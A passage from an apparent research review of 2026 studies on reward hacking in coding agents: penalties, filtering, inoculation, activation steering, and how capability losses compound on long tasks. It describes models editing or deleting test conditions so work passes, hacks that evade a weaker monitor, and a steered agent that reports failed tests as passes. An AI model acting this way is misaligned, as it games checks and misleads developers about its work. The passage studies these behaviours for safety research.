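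All four brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on the true reward differed widely. With filtering, the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. With penalties, it recovered and was still improving at the end of training. With inoculation, it fell early and only partly recovered. The milder defensive prompt left it near 0.4, and the stricter one reduced it to zero.

Lack of practice plausibly explains the weaker result with inoculation. The inoculated model used the loophole on nearly every training problem, so it rarely had to do any arithmetic to earn its reward. Ward and colleagues tested their deletable neurons in the same environment, and their results fit this explanation. Inoculation left the model worse at the puzzles than their method did when every problem could be hacked, but it did as well as their method when only half of the problems could be hacked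 and the model had to solve the rest honestly.

The two studies disagree about penalties, probably because their monitors differed. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every hack, while Ward and colleagues' monitor detected only hacks that replaced the whole test. Penalising these hacks in Ward's study eliminated them, but the model learned to delete one of the test's conditions instead, and did so in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on this monitor would have found no hacks and mistaken the false credit from those attempts for honest work.

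### When learning to hack improves honest scores

In the results so far, the models that learned to hack were also worse at honest work. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found more mixed results with agents. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that could be hacked, along with versions of it that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. The tasks included programming contests and bugs in real software, and the models could make up to 32 tool calls per attempt.

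They measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, which alters existing tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions and no honest solution can pass. On the altered version of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, gpt-oss-20b's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. They measured ability on the original tasks, which have correct tests. The training raised the share of tasks solved on LiveCodeBench but lowered it on SWE-bench, which consists of bugs from real Python projects.

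The rise may include some false credit. The models can see the tests, so one that has learned to write special cases for them could do so on the original tasks too. That code would count as a solution unless hidden tests caught it. False credit can only raise a score, so it can't explain the fall on SWE-bench. But learning to hack doesn't inevitably cause that fall. When Khursheed and colleagues mixed in training on the written rules, one model's SWE-bench score rose from 49% to 57%, though it hacked no less.

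In another of the mixed runs, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 66% to 82%. Suppose a developer then removed the hacking and the score fell to 74%, which is 8 points below the hacking model and 8 points above the model before training. Measuring from 82% would count any false credit in that score as ability lost in the removal, while measuring from 66% would attribute to the removal skills that the model picked up while it was learning to hack.

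The fairest baseline is a model that had the same amount of practice on similar tasks without the loopholes. Wu and Tang, and Wong and colleagues, each trained one. Khursheed and colleagues came close by training two models for the same number of steps on bug-fixing tasks whose tests could not be edited. These models hacked far less on the altered LiveCodeBench, at 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after the hackable training. But the comparison of scores on the original tasks doesn't include them, so it can't separate the effect of learning to hack from that of practising on code. These models also practised only on bugs, while the hackable training included contest problems, and that difference alone could affect LiveCodeBench scores.

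### Prevention and removal

Nearly all of this evidence concerns stopping a model from learning to reward hack. Removing the habit from a model that has already been trained is a different problem, and could reduce its capabilities more.

| Study | What the researchers did | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | Penalised hacks from the start of reinforcement learning | Prevention |
| Wong and colleagues | Penalised or discarded hacks, or used inoculation, during reinforcement learning | Prevention |
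| Khalifa and colleagues | Filtered data beforehand, or used penalties and prompts during reinforcement learning | Prevention |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Rewarded hacking and measured the effects | Learning the disposition |
| Ward and colleagues | Steered hacking into extra neurons during training, then deleted them | Removal prepared in advance |

A model that is prevented from reward hacking spends its training on honest attempts instead of hacks, so an improvement in ability is unsurprising. Removing the habit after training requires separating it from skills it may be entangled with in the weights. Phi's 10.8-point gain on LeetCode under the penalty is therefore no evidence of what would happen if someone trained the habit out of the Phi that hacks 99.9% of the time.

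One result from Jiang and colleagues comes closer to removal. Over the first 120 steps with a weak penalty, 29.8% of their models' passes still came from cheating, and the models passed honestly in 23.1% of attempts. In the runs they continued, which were only some of these, cheating had fallen to 0.0% of passes between steps 260 and 360, and honest passes were at 21.3% of attempts. These figures imply that the observed pass rate fell by more than a third, from about 33% to 21%. Most of that drop was lost false credit, since the honest pass rate fell by less than 2 points.

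The comparison is rough. The earlier figures average 16 runs and the later ones only 6, and the habit was never as established as Phi's. Longer training may also have lowered the honest rate for other reasons, since honest passes fell from around 30% to 19.9% over the same period under a strong penalty, where almost no cheating remained to be removed. The honest passes also come from problems where the model could still cheat, so they reflect its disposition as well as its ability. Still, this is what one would expect if a moderately established habit could be trained away with little loss of ability.

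### Models that stop hacking and stop trying

False credit makes removal appear to reduce ability more than it does. Looking only at whether the hacks have gone can lead to the opposite error, because the model may also have stopped seriously attempting hard tasks. In the extreme case, Khalifa and colleagues used a stricter prompt to tell the model that any trick would invalidate its solution. Judged by the hack rate alone, the prompt succeeded, but the true reward was zero, so the model was no longer solving anything.

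Penalties can create a similar incentive. On a hard problem, an honest attempt will usually fail and may be wrongly flagged as a hack. In Wu and Tang's scheme, a program that compiles earns 0.5 whether or not it is a serious attempt, so a model could learn to submit a simple, harmless-looking program as the safest answer. None of these studies reports how often this happened.

A rise in the overall verified score doesn't rule it out. In the worked example, the score rose from 45 to 50. Suppose that 60 of the 100 tasks were fairly easy and 40 were hard:

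| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Hard tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 37 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| After removal | 48 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The total is 5 points higher, but the model now solves only a quarter as many hard tasks as before. Its observed score on hard tasks fell from 23 to 2, and 6 of the 21 lost points were real solutions. A developer who looked only at that score might attribute the whole drop to false credit.

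Reporting verified scores separately by difficulty would reveal this loss, but not whether the model had lost a skill or only a habit. The same question arose with the retrained agent that may have stopped calling its tools. To answer it, a developer would need to separate the failures where the model made a serious attempt from those where it gave up or barely started.

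## Suppressing reward hacking in long agent runs

Penalties and filtered data are mainly ways to prevent a model from learning to cheat. If a model already cheats, its developer can instead use steering, which changes the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to Qwen3.5-27B in long programming runs and concludes that it greatly reduced hacking without significant loss of capability. The evidence that hacking fell is strong, but the paper's test of capability could have missed a large loss.

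The tasks come from ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of programming problems altered so that a model can pass only by hacking. In the version used here, a test file requires the same function call to return two different values. The agent can submit up to 10 times and learns after each attempt that the tests failed. It can edit the test file but is told not to.

Meek and colleagues started with 103 transcripts of Qwen working on such tasks, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. A run could last 120 turns and typically reached about 80,000 tokens, taking about three hours on an H200 GPU. They built their steering directions from 24 of the hacked runs and used another 8 to choose settings. The final test used the tasks from the remaining 10, plus 20 tasks on which Qwen had not hacked.

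### A direction for hacking

A judge model, GLM-5, labelled the sentences in each transcript. In "hack" sentences, Qwen planned or carried out a hack. In "decline" sentences, it rejected hacking or decided to submit an honest solution that it knew would fail. For each label, Meek and colleagues took the average activation in those sentences, subtracted the average for the rest of the reasoning in the same run, and averaged the differences over runs. Comparing sentences within a run helps keep the task's topic from affecting the result.

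This gives two directions, v_hack and v_decline. With each scaled to length 1, the steering direction is

u = (v_hack − v_decline) ÷ ‖v_hack − v_decline‖

The projection of an activation h onto this direction, p = u · h, is high when h resembles activations from hack sentences and low when it resembles those from decline sentences. Meek and colleagues steered at layer 35 of 64, where the projection best separated the two kinds of sentence.

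The projection fluctuated a lot before a hack. Its highest value over recent tokens predicted a hack better than its average did, which suggested intervening only at the peaks.

### Capping and adding

The usual way to steer is to add the same amount, s, to every token's activation along the direction. Capping changes only the activations whose projection exceeds a threshold, τ:

adding: h becomes h + s × u, so p becomes p + s

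capping: h becomes h − max(0, p − τ) × u, so p becomes the smaller of p and τ

If three tokens have projections of 3, −2 and −10, adding −4 gives −1, −6 and −14, while capping at −4 gives −4, −4 and −10.

Capping leaves the third token unchanged because it was already far from hacking. Meek and colleagues argue that such small, selective changes are less likely to damage other abilities. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced the technique to keep chat models in their usual assistant character. It reports nearly 60% fewer harmful responses, with roughly unchanged scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and a test of emotional intelligence. However, those same scores were used to help choose the setting, and none of the four benchmarks involves a long task.

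Meek and colleagues also tried two other directions. They trained an "optimised" vector to make 108 hacking sentences less probable and six short honest statements more probable. They also wrote a list of principles against hacking, added it to the prompt, and built a "principles" vector from the sentences in which Qwen cited it. They could add a constant with this vector or use a floor, which raises low projections to a threshold instead of lowering high ones.

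### Less hacking, similar scores

Each setting had 60 runs on the impossible tasks, two for each of 30 tasks, and 60 on the original, solvable versions. The table shows percentages of runs, with 90% intervals, for some of the 22 conditions. A submission counts as honest if GLM-5 judged that the run ended with a genuine attempt at the impossible task.

| Intervention | Hacked | Honest submission | Original task solved |
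|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 (18–37) | 60 (49–70) | 75 (65–83) |
| Hacking direction, capped at −8 | 3 (1–10) | 72 (61–80) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, capped at −16 | 0 (0–4) | 85 (76–91) | 73 (63–82) |
| Hacking direction, adding −4 | 2 (0–7) | 88 (80–94) | 70 (60–79) |
| Hacking direction, adding −8 | 0 (0–4) | 77 (67–84) | 70 (60–79) |
| Optimised vector, capped at −8 | 2 (0–7) | 75 (65–83) | 63 (53–73) |
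| Optimised vector, adding 16 | 0 (0–4) | 92 (84–96) | 82 (72–88) |
| Optimised vector, adding 20 | 0 (0–4) | 95 (88–98) | 72 (61–80) |
| Principles in the prompt only | 2 (0–7) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |
| Principles vector, floor at 16.5 | 10 (5–18) | 58 (48–68) | 73 (63–82) |
| Principles vector, adding 16 | 3 (1–10) | 83 (74–90) | 68 (58–77) |

Most of the interventions cut the number of hacked runs from 16 to 2 or 0, a drop far too large to be chance. Meek and colleagues did not include a random-edit control, but in a similar experiment on a related model, described below, a random direction had no effect on cheating.

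With the hacking direction capped at −8, there were 14 fewer hacks but only 7 more honest submissions. The other 7 runs presumably ended with no submission or with a failed hack. The optimised vector was much better at replacing hacks with honest submissions, but several of the statements it was trained to promote were about submitting honestly.

Putting the principles in the prompt worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They show that adding one sentence telling the model to pass the tests regardless of its other rules undid most of the improvement. They do not report testing steering with the same sentence.

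### How much loss could 60 runs miss?

With 60 runs per model and a solve rate of 75%, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only drops of about 22 points or more, nearly a third of Qwen's score. The minimum detectable drop is larger for conclusions about programming tasks in general, because the 60 runs cover only 30 different tasks.

The possible losses also differ between interventions that show no significant loss. By the usual one-sided bound, the data rule out a loss of more than about 11 points for the hacking direction capped at −8, but only a loss of more than about 25 points for the optimised vector capped at −8.

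Meek and colleagues also say that adding the optimised vector slightly increased capability, to 82%. That is 49 solved runs against 45 without it, a difference well within chance, and adding the same vector at a slightly higher strength solved 43. With 20 steered settings measured on the same tasks, the best result is probably partly due to luck. As a safeguard, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes deciding in advance how much capability loss is acceptable, choosing one setting under that limit, and not choosing again after seeing the final test.

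Pooling the settings reduces the uncertainty slightly. The published percentages imply that the steered models solved about 878 of 1,200 original tasks, or 73%. But the unsteered model had only 60 runs, so even this average is compatible with a loss of about 11 points. More runs of the unsteered model would have made every comparison more precise.

These scores show no sign that capping preserves ability better than adding. For the hacking direction, the average solve rate was 75% with capping and 72% with adding, a difference that could easily be chance. For the optimised vectors, it was 66% with capping and 77% with adding. That gap is 2.2 standard errors, but it is also the most striking of several possible comparisons. Capping the optimised vectors may really reduce ability more than adding them does, which is worth testing with more runs.

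The hack labels from the judge model, GLM-5, agreed only moderately with human labels (an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and its errors could affect both the steering direction and the count of honest submissions. These errors matter less for measuring capability, because the solve rate depends on the tests in the original tasks. If the unsteered Qwen passed some of those tests by hacking, its 75% solve rate overstates its real ability, and steering reduced that ability by less than the difference in scores.

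A more serious limit is that all the agent runs used one model and one kind of task, writing a single function. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, steered agents in a text game with added loopholes and reduced exploitation in some models. Their steering results don't include the change in real task success, so they can't be used to check the effect on capability beyond that one model and task.

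### Coherence in short answers

Meek and colleagues report no general benchmark such as MMLU or IFEval, and they did not measure coherence in the agent runs. They did measure it on 309 written requests from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset in which each request states a grading rule that is easy to exploit. GLM-5 marked an answer as degenerate if it was empty, unfinished or stuck in repetition. The "retrained" vector is a version of the optimised one that promotes refusing to hack without mentioning submission. These are percentages with 90% intervals:

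| Intervention | Hacked | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 (38–47) | 4 (2–6) |
| Hacking direction, adding −24 | 28 (24–32) | 1 (0–2) |
| Principles vector, adding 24 | 27 (23–31) | 3 (2–5) |
| Principles vector, floor at 40 | 30 (26–35) | 7 (5–10) |
| Optimised vector, adding 20 | 23 (19–27) | 11 (8–14) |
| Retrained vector, capped at −15 | 23 (19–27) | 3 (2–5) |
| Retrained vector, adding 24 | 12 (10–16) | 6 (4–8) |
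| Retrained vector, adding 28 | 6 (4–8) | 11 (8–14) |

Here, adding the optimised vector at strength 20 raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%, a difference of more than three standard errors. The same vector at the same strength had looked nearly harmless in the agent runs, but a loss of 7 points would probably have gone unnoticed there.

When both methods left 23% of answers hacked, capping the retrained vector produced far fewer degenerate answers than adding the optimised vector. This is some support for capping, although the two vectors were trained differently.

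A steering strength that is safe for short answers may be too strong for agents, so a developer who calibrates it in chat could steer an agent too strongly without knowing it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the strength needed to change refusals in chat and in tool-using agents. Gemma-3-12B reached half the full effect in agents at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more strength in agents than in chat.

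### Reading a failed test as a pass

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found this kind of loss, and the usual checks barely detected it. They steered Qwen3.6-27B, a close relative of Meek and colleagues' model, along a direction they call task badness. To find this direction, they had the model write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, going well or badly, and took the difference in average activations between the two sets. None of the stories involved hacking.

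In runs on ImpossibleBench that ended in cheating, the projection onto this direction usually rose over the preceding turns. They then subtracted the direction, at strengths given as a fraction of the activation's length, on one impossible task that the unsteered model nearly always cheated on:

| Strength | Runs that cheated | Replies noting that the tests contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | Not given |
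| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column covers replies to a rejected submission in runs that did not cheat. At −0.25, the model still identified the contradiction and kept trying honest repairs until it ran out of submissions. A random direction did not change the cheating rate. Scores on general benchmarks stayed within two points.

At −0.5, cheating disappeared because the model stopped recognizing its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after the software showed a failure. GSM8K fell by 5.8 points and MMLU-Pro by 3.7, while IFEval held steady, so the benchmarks barely reflected how badly the agent was impaired. The agent also succeeded in all 20 runs on the solvable version of the task, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues point out that this control can't detect the problem, because an agent that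 has solved a task is correct to report that it passed.

The evidence comes from one task and an extreme dose, but it directly shows that standard measures can miss damage to agentic work. An agent that can't recognise failure would be useless for debugging.

The same blind spot could affect Meek and colleagues' results. They count a submission as honest even when the agent wrongly believes that its honest program has passed. Their analysis of the words that each steering direction promotes, which used the Jacobian lens, gives some reason to check for this. Steering away from hacking promoted "confirm", "corroborate" and "correct". Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found "confirm", "no error" and "no problem" among the words at the opposite end from task badness.

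Both lists are about confirming that something is right, but that doesn't prove the two directions do the same thing. Qwen solved only 75% of the original tasks, so some of its successes probably required it to notice a failure and try again. Severe blindness to failures should therefore have lowered the solve rate, but milder blindness could have gone undetected. Counting how often the steered agents misreported a test result would settle the question without new runs.

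### What long runs cost

Meek and colleagues say that computing limits kept them to two runs per task. Their 22 conditions required 1,320 runs on the impossible tasks alone, or about 4,000 processor-hours at three processor-hours per run.

If steering changes the outcome of 30% of tasks, a developer who wants to detect a 5-point loss would need about 940 tasks, even with a paired comparison. Running both models on every task would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly eight months on one processor. At about $3 an hour, testing a single setting would cost roughly $17,000. The cost would be lower if several runs could share a processor or if solvable tasks took less time, but each further setting would add about half the cost of the first.

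Short agent tasks are far cheaper to run than long ones. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports 1,800 runs of up to five turns, completed in about 12 hours on one H200, an average of 24 seconds each. The whole project cost about $250. But an agent has little chance to fail repeatedly, lose track of its work or give up within five turns.

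### What hacking and declining have in common

Meek and colleagues noticed that v_hack and v_decline point in partly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.35. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles.) The two decisions are opposites, but both tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, shortly before the model calls a tool, when it has settled on a way to finish.

The cosine is weak evidence by itself. Meek and colleagues measured both directions against the rest of the reasoning, so anything that distinguishes both kinds of sentence from that reasoning raises the cosine. Three groups of activations at equal distances from one another would give a cosine of 0.5 even if hacking and declining had no special link.

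They therefore built a separate direction for approaching an action. They compared activations 20 to 60 tokens before the end of a stretch of reasoning with activations more than 200 tokens before it, leaving out stretches that contained hacking or declining. They matched the two groups by how long the model had already been reasoning, so that the direction would not just measure elapsed time. Given one token of each kind from new runs, the direction identified the one nearer the end 74% of the time (90% interval 70% to 79%), compared with 56% for a predictor that used only the token's position.

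This direction had a cosine of 0.63 with the component shared by hacking and declining. That is much better evidence that the shared component reflects readiness to act, though it doesn't prove that the component causes action. Zhong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that agents cheat partly because they have no other way to finish a task. When agents could stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on altered software bugs fell from 54% to 9%. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

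Suppressing v_hack alone might make the agent less ready to finish anything. Subtracting v_decline avoids most of this, because the difference between two directions of equal length is at right angles to their sum. But the steering direction u still has a cosine of −0.24 with the direction for approaching an action, so pushing away from hacking also pushes the model somewhat towards finishing.

That helps on an impossible task, but it could make the agent submit too early on a hard but solvable one. Meek and colleagues don't report the length of the steered runs or separate results for hard tasks, either of which might have revealed this.

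### Five traits and one habit of asking

Yap's experiment suggests that steering can change an agent's readiness to act even when it targets something else. He tried to control five traits in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference.

For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out more or less of it. He passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them into many separate features, and used those features to fit a predictor of the trait. He then converted the predictor's weights back into a direction in the model's activations. The agents faced 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user.

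Without steering, the model mostly asked. At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. For the rise, Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the typical spread between runs) was 1.01, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 1.43, which is a large effect. Two other vectors also moved the model from asking to acting, but towards different tools:

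| Vector and strength | Tool calls in 50 scenarios | Asked the user | Searched the web | Ran code | Used files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 111 | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% |
| Tool use, 3 | 213 | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% |
| Deference, 2, on the prompt only | 87 | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user. These are the effect sizes at strength 2, applied to every token:

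| Vector | Autonomy (no questions to the user) | Other tool calls | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The conclusion is convincing for only three of the vectors. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, so a run in which the agent does nothing also counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but they shortened the runs and had no significant effect on the number of other tool calls. Yap describes them as suppressing behaviour without redirecting it.

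Some vectors also had the opposite of their expected effect. Adding the persistence vector made the agent stop sooner, and adding the deference vector made it consult the user less. Perhaps any strong edit makes the model less likely to consult the user. A control with random edits would test this, but Yap doesn't report one. Some of the edits were also very large, up to about 13 times the typical activation size.

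### Entanglement with agency, and lost skill

Together, the two studies make it plausible that a habit such as reward hacking is entangled with agency, meaning readiness to act and finish tasks without help. Meek and colleagues found a shared component in the model's activations, and Yap found that vectors for supposedly different traits affected the same choice between asking and acting.

Yap's tool-use and risk vectors, at the same layer, are almost at right angles, yet both greatly reduced how often the model asked the user. Steering along u could therefore still affect how readily the agent acts, even though u is at right angles to the component shared by hacking and declining.

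The connection between the studies is loose, however. They used different models and very different tasks. Yap's autonomy vector had no measurable effect when he applied it only to the text the model generated, whereas Meek and colleagues steered only generated reasoning and nearly eliminated hacking, so the two interventions may work differently. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' moderate dose reduced cheating while making the agent persist longer with honest repairs, so suppressing cheating needn't make an agent passive.

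Neither study shows that a model lost a skill. Yap counted tool calls but didn't check whether the agents completed their tasks. An agent that runs code instead of asking a question may be doing useful work or causing problems. Meek and colleagues did check task completion, but they could have detected only a very large loss.

A lower score might reflect a changed habit rather than a lost capability, as with the retrained agent that may have stopped calling its tools. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a single direction controlled how often Qwen3-4B used a search tool, a calculator and Python. The unsteered model hardly ever searched on a set of questions where it answered only 29% correctly. Steering it to search more improved its accuracy without teaching it anything new.

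Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, any capability the agent loses should return when the steering stops. To find out whether the agent can still do the work while steered, a developer could start the original and steered models from the same point halfway through a task, require each to take the next action, and check whether that action is correct. If the steered model does as well as the original on this test but worse over the whole task, steering has probably changed when it chooses to act or stop. If it does worse even when it has to act, steering has interfered with the skill.

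## How small losses grow with the length of a task

An agent that makes one mistake in every hundred steps will fail most tasks that require a hundred correct steps in a row. If removing a disposition makes mistakes only slightly more common, it could therefore do a lot of harm on long tasks but no visible harm on short questions.

### From one step to a hundred

In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and any failure ruins the task. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and so on:

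chance of completing the task = p^n

Suppose that removing a disposition lowers p from 0.99 to 0.985.

| Steps | Original completes | Edited completes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 86.0% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 47.0% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 22.1% | 14.5 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 4.9% | 8.5 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6 |

The gap is widest at about 81 steps, where the original model completes 44% of tasks and the edited model 29%. It shrinks again on longer tasks because both models nearly always fail. A test can therefore miss the loss if its tasks are too short or too long.

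Setting p^n to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that a model completes half the time:

half-success length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, lowering per-step accuracy from 99% to 98.5% reduces the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to 46. Accuracy drops by only half a percentage point, but the error rate, which determines this length, rises by half, from 1% to 1.5%.

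Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short benchmarks understate progress. The formula also implies that a small loss of accuracy per step can greatly shorten the tasks a model can complete. They measured how many simple additions a model could chain in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the simple model held, their accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would produce a fivefold difference in the number of additions.

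A short-answer benchmark is unlikely to detect such differences. Reliably detecting even the half-point loss would take about 7,700 single-step questions per model, nearly six times as many as there are in GSM8K's test set. With 100-step tasks, about 150 would be enough, but those contain up to 15,000 steps. Long tasks would therefore have no great statistical advantage if the simple model were exactly right. They are worth running mainly because the simple model isn't exactly right, and because they require abilities that no single step does.

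Compounding could explain most of the drop in multi-step performance after Sun and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B. Applying the formula to the model's API-Bank scores gives a 63% chance that three calls in a row succeed before retraining and a 27% chance after. The model's actual scores on multi-step tasks were 64% before and 17% after, but these come from a different benchmark, so the comparison is rough.

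### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the necessary information and instructions, so errors could come only from carrying them out.

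Of the seven models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above that level and got worse as the task went on.

The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only looked up words or only added two numbers, so testing these skills separately would have shown no problem. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied to them, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. An edit could therefore damage a model's ability to keep a running total without lowering its scores on lookup or addition alone.

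To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last stated, so this further drop shows that wrong answers in the history made new mistakes more likely, and were not just carried forward. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled long histories well but still lost accuracy when those histories contained mistakes.

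Earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3 models less accurate when they reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the software deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may give each turn a fresh start. The other is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the conversation. If the second reason is correct, an edit aimed at a habit learned in reinforcement learning might also weaken this resistance to earlier mistakes, and the loss would appear only after the first few mistakes. This is a guess, since Sinha and colleagues tested no edited models, but the same rewritten conversations would be an easy way to check it.

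The effect is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar effect had occurred in about 20% of them on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that deciding which step was wrong in such tasks is subjective.

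### Half-lives

Real tasks have no predefined number of steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR defined a model's time horizon as the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that p^n fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve when n counted minutes of human work instead of steps. Each agent would then have a half-life, the added task length that halves its chance of success, and doubling the length of a task would square that chance. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took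 the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently by mistake), but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that averaging over people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

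In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve has one extra parameter, k:

chance of success at length t = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

where T is the 50% horizon. With k = 1, this is the half-life model. In every AI model examined, k was significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. A value below 1 means that the failure rate declines with length.

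Suppose again that an edit raises the failure rate by half at every stage. Multiplying the exponent by 1.5 and solving for the new horizon gives T × 1.5^(−1 ÷ k). With k = 1, the horizon falls by a third, as in the worked example. With k = 0.6, it falls by about half, from 69 steps to 35, because success declines more gradually along the flatter curve and tasks must be much shorter before the success rate returns to 50%. The simplest model may therefore understate how far a small loss shortens the horizon.

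A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining rate even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains good evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

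An agent's failures on a given task are strongly correlated between runs, contrary to the p^n model. Much of the variation in success comes from which tasks the agent can do at all. Removing a disposition might leave most tasks unaffected but make the agent unable to do a few, which would look very different from a small, even rise in the error rate.

### Mistakes that an agent repairs

The simplest model also treats every mistake as fatal, although a competent agent notices many of its mistakes and fixes them. If it repairs a share r of them before they do harm, then

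effective success per step = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

assuming that a repair is complete and takes no extra steps.

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes repaired | Tasks of 100 steps completed | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 37% | 69 |
| 98.5% | 0% | 22% | 46 |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 346 |
| 98.5% | 80% | 74% | 231 |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 138 |

For an agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes, the half-point loss of accuracy lowers its success rate on a 100-step task by 8 points. If its accuracy stays at 99% but its repair rate falls to 50%, its success rate drops by 21 points and its half-success length by 60%. A test of single steps could not detect this second loss, however many questions it had, because the agent is as accurate as before and single questions give it no earlier mistakes to repair.

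Something like this happened to Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' steered agent, which stopped cheating but began to report failed tests as passes. An agent that misreports failed tests can repair very few of its mistakes. To measure r directly, one could borrow Sinha and colleagues' method and insert the same mistakes halfway through a task for the original and edited models, then count how often each model detects and fixes them.

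### Sudden derailment

Performance doesn't decline gradually in every long run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes the idea that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It cites evidence that coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, and that failures cluster at one stage of the work instead of spreading evenly over it.

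The most striking example from Chen and colleagues is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. They report that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filling up, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them.

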